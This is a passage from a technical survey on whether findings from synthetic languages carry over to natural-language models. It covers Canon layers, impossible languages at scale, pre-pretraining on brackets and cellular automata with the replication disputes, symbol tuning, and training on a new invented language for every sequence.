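A later part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes the arithmetic study, tests whether findings from synthetic tasks carry over to natural-language models. The findings concern Canon layers, which add to each token's internal state a weighted sum of the states of that token and the three before it. Synthetic tasks with models under 100 million parameters had suggested that these layers would improve transformers and help a simple type of linear model, which keeps a fixed-size memory of the text, catch up with more elaborate linear models.

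To test these predictions, the author, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. At every size, the worst transformer with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best one without them. The models with Canon layers also encoded word positions differently, so the layers may not account for the whole difference. The simple linear model came within 0.3 points of a more elaborate one.

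Most of these differences had not shown up in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on only 100 billion tokens of natural text. Someone testing at that scale would have wrongly concluded that the effects do not carry over to natural language.

In the larger runs, each model read three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then had to give Bob's birth year without writing any steps. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, although the largest transformers reached about 50% when the prompt contained no other text. Allen-Zhu takes this as a reason to compare architectures on synthetic tasks, which reveal differences in multi-step reasoning. But if all the natural-language models are close to guessing, the experiment can't show whether the synthetic ranking is right. Since the models in *ImplicitHop* could combine facts in the prompt,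 the ranking should be testable with larger models.

### Impossible languages and larger models

Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks rules that all human languages seem to follow. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models would learn such languages as easily as real ones and therefore tell us little about human language. Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by altering English text, for example by scrambling its word order, and training small GPT-2 models on the results. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the impossible versions.

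*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered text than on ordinary text. A gap of 0% would mean the model predicted both equally well.

| Change to the English text | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
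|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd-numbered ones | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Scrambled in the same way for every sentence of a given length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Scrambled at random | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| Reversed after a randomly placed marker | 10% | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Verb ending replaced by a marker four words later | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models master impossible languages as long as the changes follow a rule. Random scrambling, which has no rule to learn, serves as a control, and the gap for scrambled text didn't close.

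Size probably isn't the main reason for the smaller gaps. The Llama and Qwen models had already trained on 9 and 18 trillion tokens of text, thousands of times more than GPT-2. The Qwen models all had the same amount of pretraining, so comparing them shows the effect of size more clearly. Going from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters reduced the gap for fixed scrambling from 22% to 17%, and almost all of that drop came between 7 and 14 billion. Even the smallest Qwen model had a much smaller gap than GPT-2, and on most of the altered languages its gap was also smaller than that of a Llama model six times its size.

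Whether the gap shrinks also depends on how it is measured. Fixed scrambling raised GPT-2's average penalty (the logarithm of its perplexity) from 3.15 to 3.61, or by 15%, and the largest Qwen model's from 0.90 to 1.06, or by 17%. The increase was smaller for Qwen in absolute terms, but not relative to the penalty on ordinary text. For the moved verb marker, the relative increase did shrink, from 9% to about 1%.

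The two studies also address different questions. Kallini and colleagues studied what a model learns easily when it starts with no prior training on language. A pretrained model that adapts to scrambled English can use what it has already learned about English words and their meanings. The result on small models could still hold for large ones trained from scratch. Settling that would require training small and large models from random parameters on the same altered text.

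### Testing carry-over with a paired experiment

These cases are too few and too varied to establish general rules, but effects seem more likely to carry over under some conditions. Comparisons have carried over most clearly, such as whether misalignment follows task more than topic or whether one architecture beats another. Absolute scores have carried over much less reliably. A small model's success at a task is more informative than its failure. If a small transformer learns to plan a calculation, training can produce that ability, whereas a failure may come from the model's size, too little variety in the data or the way the researcher trained it. Carry-over also seems more likely when the synthetic training resembles natural training in ways that matter for the question. For combining facts, that means training on every token and using each fact in several contexts.

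A paired experiment tests whether an effect carries over by making the same change in a synthetic language and in natural text. Suppose models trained on the three-place language use the number of links as a shortcut unless the training data are balanced. The natural half of the experiment could use descriptions of real bus and ferry routes, with questions about whether a traveler can get from one place to another. Researchers would train models on four datasets, one balanced and one unbalanced for each kind of text, and test them on texts where the number of links suggests the wrong answer. They would then compare how much accuracy models lose from unbalanced training in the synthetic language and in natural text.

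Suppose the loss is 30 points in the synthetic language and 12 points in natural text. With ten training runs per condition and a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, each loss has a standard error of 8 × √(2/10) ≈ 3.6 points, so both are well above what chance would produce. The difference between them is 18 points, with a standard error of 8 × √(4/10) ≈ 5.1, so the effect reappears in natural text but is weaker. A difference of only 5 points wouldn't show that the losses are equal, because the true difference could easily be 10 points or more.

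When synthetic and natural-language results differ, testing intermediate versions can help find the cause. Researchers could put invented names into the natural descriptions, or real names into the template sentences, and see where the effect changes. Balesni and colleagues did this when they replaced one invented fact with a real one. Researchers also need to vary model size and pretraining separately, for example by training a small and a large model from scratch and fine-tuning pretrained models of the same two sizes.

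It also helps to write down the expected result before running the natural-language experiments, since natural datasets offer many ways to define a topic, a task or a cue. The models must also answer ordinary questions of both kinds well above chance for the absence of an effect to be informative.

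## Whether training on synthetic languages improves natural-language models

Researchers also use synthetic languages as training material. In pre-pretraining, a model first learns to predict meaningless text, such as strings of brackets, and then trains on natural text in the usual way. Researchers want to know whether it ends up better at natural text than a model that skipped the first phase. A paired experiment doesn't answer this, because brackets could be a poor model of English grammar and still give a network parameters that are a good starting point for learning English.

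Synthetic languages are attractive for training because a generator can produce as much text as needed, while good natural text is limited. Researchers disagree about whether training on synthetic text before natural text (pre-pretraining) works, and the main studies on both sides date from 2026.

### Early experiments

*Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages* (Budnikov and Yamshchikov, 2025) describes the first results. In 2020, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained a recurrent network on music, Java code or nested parentheses, then retrained only its embeddings on Spanish. It predicted Spanish better than a network that started from random parameters. Other researchers found similar effects with transformers and with artificial languages made of random word sequences.

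Budnikov and Yamshchikov trained a tiny transformer on three bracket languages, then trained part of it further on English children's stories. They scored it on simple fill-in questions, using the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities it gave the right and wrong answers. The best bracket-trained model averaged 0.23, while the same network trained on English from the start averaged 0.44. Because most of the bracket-trained layers stayed fixed, the result shows only that a model can learn part of what English requires from brackets. It doesn't show whether bracket training is a good starting point for training the whole model on English.

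In 2022, Wu, Li and Liang, in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, asked how much of the benefit of natural pretraining a synthetic task can provide. They fine-tuned a small T5 on six tasks, including summarization and translating program code, and measured

(score after synthetic training − score from random parameters) / (score after natural pretraining − score from random parameters)

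The best existing method, a set of puzzles about substituting symbols, averaged 67%. A much simpler task called Set, which deletes repeated tokens so that "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b", averaged 65%. Wu and colleagues then replaced the numbers in each block of the Set model's parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. This still gave 39%, so starting with numbers of a suitable size was enough to get more than half of Set's benefit. They also found no gain in efficiency, since 10,000 training steps on Wikipedia helped more than 30,000 steps on the substitution puzzles did.

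### Nested brackets

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) looked for a synthetic language that contains nested dependencies, as natural sentences do, and that transformers can learn in a way that also works on longer strings. They chose k-Shuffle Dyck, a language with k types of brackets, each with one opening and one closing token. At each position, the generator opens a new bracket or closes an open one, with equal probability. Every bracket must eventually close, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}".

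A model with 160 million parameters trained on this bracket language for 500 steps, or about 30 million tokens, then kept its parameters and trained on web text for 10,000 steps. It predicted new web text better than a model without the first phase, and better than one that had spent the 500 steps on additional web text. A model first trained on random strings did worse than one with no first phase. Text with the same three-token statistics as the bracket language, but without its rule, was less useful than the bracket language itself. Beyond a certain point, more bracket training did harm.

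In a larger run with a billion parameters, the model without brackets trained on 1.63 billion tokens. The model with brackets reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, about 33% fewer. This was a single run, and the difference in final loss was small. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, put it at about 0.6%, or 2% in perplexity. The difference in tokens is much larger because loss falls so slowly late in training that even a small gap takes many tokens to close.

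Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model still used what it had learned from brackets. They identified the half of its attention heads that mattered most for the bracket language, trained the model on web text, and then disabled the other half. The model did better with the identified heads than with a random half, so those heads had remained important. It did better still with all its heads, so the disabled ones mattered too.

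### Neural cellular automata

A cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the state of its neighbors. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* uses a 12 × 12 grid with ten colors and a different rule for every sequence.

The generator fills the grid with random colors and creates a small neural network with random parameters, which serves as the rule without any training. The network computes each cell's next color from the cell and its eight neighbors. After running the rule for many steps, the generator compresses the result with the file compressor gzip. It keeps only runs whose compressed size is at least about half the original, which removes the most predictable ones. It then cuts each grid into 36 blocks of 2 × 2 cells. There are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible blocks, and each is a token. With a start token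 and an end token, a grid takes up 38 tokens, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens shows about 54 successive grids.

The model can predict an automaton's next grid only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones. After training the model on 164 million tokens of these grids, the researchers replaced the embeddings and the output layer, kept everything else, and trained it on natural text, mathematics or code. Perplexity was 8.6% lower than without the first phase in a model with 400 million parameters, and 4–6% lower in models with 1.6 and 3 billion. The largest model, trained on 98 billion tokens of web text, matched the final perplexity of the model without the first phase using 1.6 times fewer tokens. Training first on automata also worked better than training first on ten times as much natural text.

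The gains on reasoning tests varied more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a broader collection of tests, the share solved at least once in four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

### Repeating the bracket experiment

Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the bracket experiment in six European languages, with two tokenizers, three model sizes and four bracket languages. They trained every version three times with different random choices. For their smallest models, the table shows how many of the eight combinations of tokenizer and bracket language helped in every run, hurt in every run, or helped in some runs and hurt in others.

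| Natural language | Gain in all three runs | Mixed | Loss in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Danish | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Czech | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Dutch | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Finnish | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Albanian | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The English result holds up well. In the other five languages, 13 of 40 combinations helped in every run and 6 hurt in every run. If brackets made no difference and each run were equally likely to help or hurt, we would expect about 5 of each. Brackets therefore probably have some real benefit, although combinations that share comparison runs are not independent. A single run provides very little evidence, because more than half of these combinations helped in some runs and hurt in others.

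The most reliable combination, 128 types of properly nested brackets with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, helped in all six languages. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 gave smaller gains on average. The generator writes each bracket as a number, which Gemma's tokenizer splits into digits, so the model has to combine several tokens to identify a bracket before matching it with another. Riazhskykh and colleagues don't show that this splitting caused the smaller gains. They expected crossing brackets to help most in languages whose sentences contain many crossing dependencies, but found no such relation.

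### The same compute without synthetic text

Stern and colleagues raised two further objections to the reported gains. The models without a first phase may have started from poorly chosen random numbers, and training on natural text might have been a better use of the compute than training on synthetic text.

#### Starting values

They first reproduced an automaton experiment with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. The first phase lowered perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original study. Some difference was likely because the original study didn't specify the exact model or how it divided the data.

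The original code drew the starting values of the embeddings from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and used 0.02 for the other layers. Stern and colleagues used 0.02 for the embeddings too. This change alone improved the model without automata by 9.0%, more than adding automata had. With the same change, the model with automata did no better than the one without.

Stern and colleagues didn't search again for the best number of automaton tokens after changing the embeddings, so a small gain may still have been possible. But their result undermines an argument in the original study, which took the fact that the gains persisted in larger models and longer training as a sign that initialization didn't cause them. All those comparisons used the same initialization, so they can't show what a better one would have done. The result also fits Wu and colleagues' finding that much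 of the benefit of a synthetic task can come from the size of the starting values.

#### Extra compute

Stern and colleagues then gave a 336-million-parameter model a fixed amount of natural text and added synthetic text. They tried three methods of choosing the starting values and tuned the training settings separately for each combination. With 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text, adding either bracket or automaton text improved on the best model trained without synthetic text. With 1 billion tokens, the advantage disappeared with the best of the three methods but remained with the other two.

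Synthetic text can teach a model something useful when natural text is very scarce, but it may take a lot of synthetic text. With 50 million natural tokens, the best automaton run used 500 million synthetic ones.

#### Equal compute

In the remaining comparisons, every model had the same total compute, measured in arithmetic operations. One model trained only on natural text, and the others used the first 1%, 5% or 10% of their compute to train on a synthetic language. Besides brackets and automata, Stern and colleagues tried a language of their own, in which a text assigns values to invented names and the model has to recall the values later.

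The first test limited natural text to 100 million tokens, so the model without synthetic text had to read the same tokens repeatedly. Repetition worked better than adding any of the three synthetic languages, at every share of synthetic text, even though the shortage of natural text should have favored synthetic data. In the second test, natural text was plentiful, and the researchers searched for the best model size for each method. The table shows bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new web text using the model's predictions. Lower is better.

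| First phase | 1 × 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| Other web text, 1% | 0.9799 | 0.9232 | 0.8729 |
| Automata, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| Automata, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| Brackets, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| Brackets, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |

The synthetic phases never helped, but the damage was under 0.5%, and some of the differences at 1% were no larger than the variation between runs. The gap did not clearly shrink as compute grew. A third test trained models with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, far more than is optimal for that size, and again neither brackets nor automata improved the predictions.

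Synthetic text raised the overall scores on collections of other tests only at the smallest training budgets. Even at those budgets, a first phase of ordinary web text raised one of the scores by about as much.

The web-text comparison also revealed a flaw in earlier studies, which trained on natural text in a separate first phase and then restarted the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Stern and colleagues found that this restart worsens the final result, so they trained through both phases without one. The restart may partly explain earlier results in which brackets or automata beat natural text.

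#### Forgetting

Stern and colleagues kept testing their models on the synthetic text after the switch to natural text, to see what remained of the first phase. The models immediately began to get worse at it. Models first trained on program code likewise got worse at code. When the researchers instead mixed the same amount of synthetic text into every batch, the models kept improving at it. They also predicted natural text somewhat better than models trained with a separate phase, but the difference was not always significant, and the researchers had not tuned the settings for these runs.

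Stern and colleagues suggest that forgetting may explain why pre-pretraining doesn't help. The model's lower score on brackets is only weak evidence for this. A model that no longer sees brackets learns to assign them little probability, so its score would fall even if it still used the same mechanisms for English. The result for code is harder to explain this way, because code shares many of its tokens with ordinary text. Still, the attention heads that Hu and colleagues traced were important after the switch, so some of what a model learns in the first phase can survive.

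### Larger models and benchmark scores

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). They trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on four mixtures of web text, code and mathematics. The first phase again had 500 steps, but the batches were much larger, for a total of about 1 billion tokens of brackets. The main runs then used 21 billion tokens of natural data.

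Training first on brackets raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks covering reading comprehension, science questions and common sense. The gain was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion, 1.3 at 3 billion and 0.6 at 7 billion. Another 500 steps of natural data changed the average by 0.4 points or less. In a longer run with 3 billion parameters, the model trained on brackets scored 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while the one without them scored 62.0% after 84 billion. The bracket phase used about 1 billion tokens and saved at least 21 billion.

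If these gains are real, brackets were worth their compute, which contradicts Stern and colleagues. Several differences could explain the conflict:

- Yamaguchi and colleagues kept one way of choosing the starting values throughout. A better one might have helped the models without brackets more, as it did in the automaton experiment.
- They report benchmark scores and don't claim that the models predict text better, which is what Stern and colleagues mainly measured. A model could improve at a few skills without much effect on its average predictions.
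- Their largest runs used roughly 7 to 12 times as much compute as those of Stern and colleagues, going by the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Brackets might help only in larger models, although the gain didn't grow steadily with size.
- They trained most versions once. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model on one mixture, with three runs.

The starting values are the most important of these, because nobody has varied them at this scale. Until someone does, the benchmark gains justify studying pre-pretraining further but not adopting it. For someone with little natural text, training on that text several times is a better first option, since it worked better than adding synthetic text in the only direct comparison.

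#### Grammar or retrieval

Hu and colleagues attributed the benefit of training on brackets to grammar, since their models also became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same grammar test, BLiMP, and found a steady improvement in only 1 of 12 combinations of model size and data. On a test that requires the model to repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text, they found a steady improvement in 7 of the 12. They conclude that brackets teach a model to retrieve information from far back in the text.

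Other synthetic tasks give this explanation some support. Training on automata, where the model must look up the same place in the previous grid, raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points, although automata have no grammar. Training on Set, the task of deleting repeated tokens, lowered it by 7.2 points. A model can do Set by tracking which tokens it has seen, without finding where they were.

One bad task is weak evidence for a general rule, and the evidence against a benefit to grammar is noisy. In the longer runs, the effect of brackets on BLiMP ranged from +3.1 to −15.5 points depending on when the researchers measured it, so a small benefit would have been impossible to detect. The results for Set also carried over poorly between setups. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, Set provided almost two thirds of the benefit of natural pretraining, but those experiments compared it with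 random parameters and did not follow it with natural pretraining.

### Symbol tuning

Another approach keeps natural text and makes only the answers arbitrary. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) addresses a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. If a prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative and then gives examples, a model can take a shortcut and ignore the examples, because the instruction and the labels already explain the task.

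Wei and colleagues took 22 datasets in which the answer is one of a few categories, deleted the instructions, and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" for "positive" and "bar" for "negative". Each prompt used a new selection from a pool of about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and unrelated words. The model had to infer the symbols' meanings from 2 to 10 examples of each category. This is the same idea as giving names a new meaning in every sequence, except that the rest of the text stays natural.

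They applied symbol tuning to Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models already trained to follow instructions, and tested the models on 11 new tasks with new symbols. The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Random guessing would score 42.4%.

| Parameters | Real labels, instructions | Real labels, no instructions | Arbitrary labels, instructions | Arbitrary labels, no instructions |
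|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
| 62 billion | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540 billion | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The gains were large when the labels were meaningless and small when they were informative. The smallest model lost 6 to 7 points with real labels, perhaps because it had learned to ignore the meaning of labels even when it was useful.

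Symbol tuning also helped with tasks unlike those in training. On puzzles where the model must infer a list operation, such as removing the last element, accuracy rose by 18.2 points in the smallest model, 11.1 in the middle one and 3.6 in the largest. In another test, Wei and colleagues switched the labels in the examples, so that "negative" stood for praise. Models with ordinary instruction training mostly kept to the usual meaning and scored far below chance. Symbol tuning raised their accuracy by 26.5 to 34.0 points, but on average only to about chance.

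These results are better evidence of a practical benefit than the pre-pretraining results, because the effects are much larger. But they come from 2022 models, and on the list puzzles the benefit shrank as the models grew. The strongest recent models already perform almost as well on planning puzzles when random strings replace the names, so they may have less to gain, but finding out would take a new experiment on current models.

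### A new language for every sequence

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 150 billion tokens of synthetic text and no natural text. Their generator invents a new language for every sequence, so the model couldn't memorize any language and had to learn to infer each one from the sequence itself. Lexinvariant models also have to work out the symbols in each text, but they are trained on natural text.

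Each language is a small random program with 8 to 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1. The nodes compute new numbers from those of a few other nodes, using randomly chosen formulas and a little noise. Some nodes change at every step, and others only every second, fourth or eighth step, or less often, which creates connections between distant parts of the text. After each step, the generator turns each of the first eight numbers into a bit, depending on whether the number is in the upper or lower half of its range. These eight bits form one byte, which is the next token.

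Since computers store all text as bytes, the trained model can process text in any language. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave it Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean without changing its parameters. At the start it needed 8 bits per byte, the same as random guessing. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, it needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. The figures aren't comparable across languages, because an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character takes three.

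The model also predicted six other kinds of data better than standard compression programs did. It needed 1.54 bits per byte on program code, compared with 1.82 for the best of those programs, and 4.18 on recorded speech, compared with 4.90. The margin was small on DNA, at 1.94 compared with 1.99 for a method that uses only pairs of neighboring bytes.

Some of the results are less impressive than they appear. Given a long list that marks which whole numbers are prime, the model needed 0.28 bits per number, while a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of primes would need 0.37. But a predictor that also uses the fact that even numbers above 2 are never prime would need only about 0.30, so the model may have learned little more about primes than that.

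Natural language also had some influence on the training, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the generator's settings by how well the resulting model predicted natural text. Choosing settings this way provides far less information than a training corpus does, but it means they selected the range of invented languages partly for its usefulness on real ones. The model still predicts Wikipedia text less well than current language models do.

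The experiment shows that a network can learn to find structure in natural text without training on any. It doesn't show that training on synthetic languages would improve a model that also learns from natural text. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich propose training on both together. This would also avoid the abrupt switch after which Stern and colleagues' models forgot their synthetic languages.
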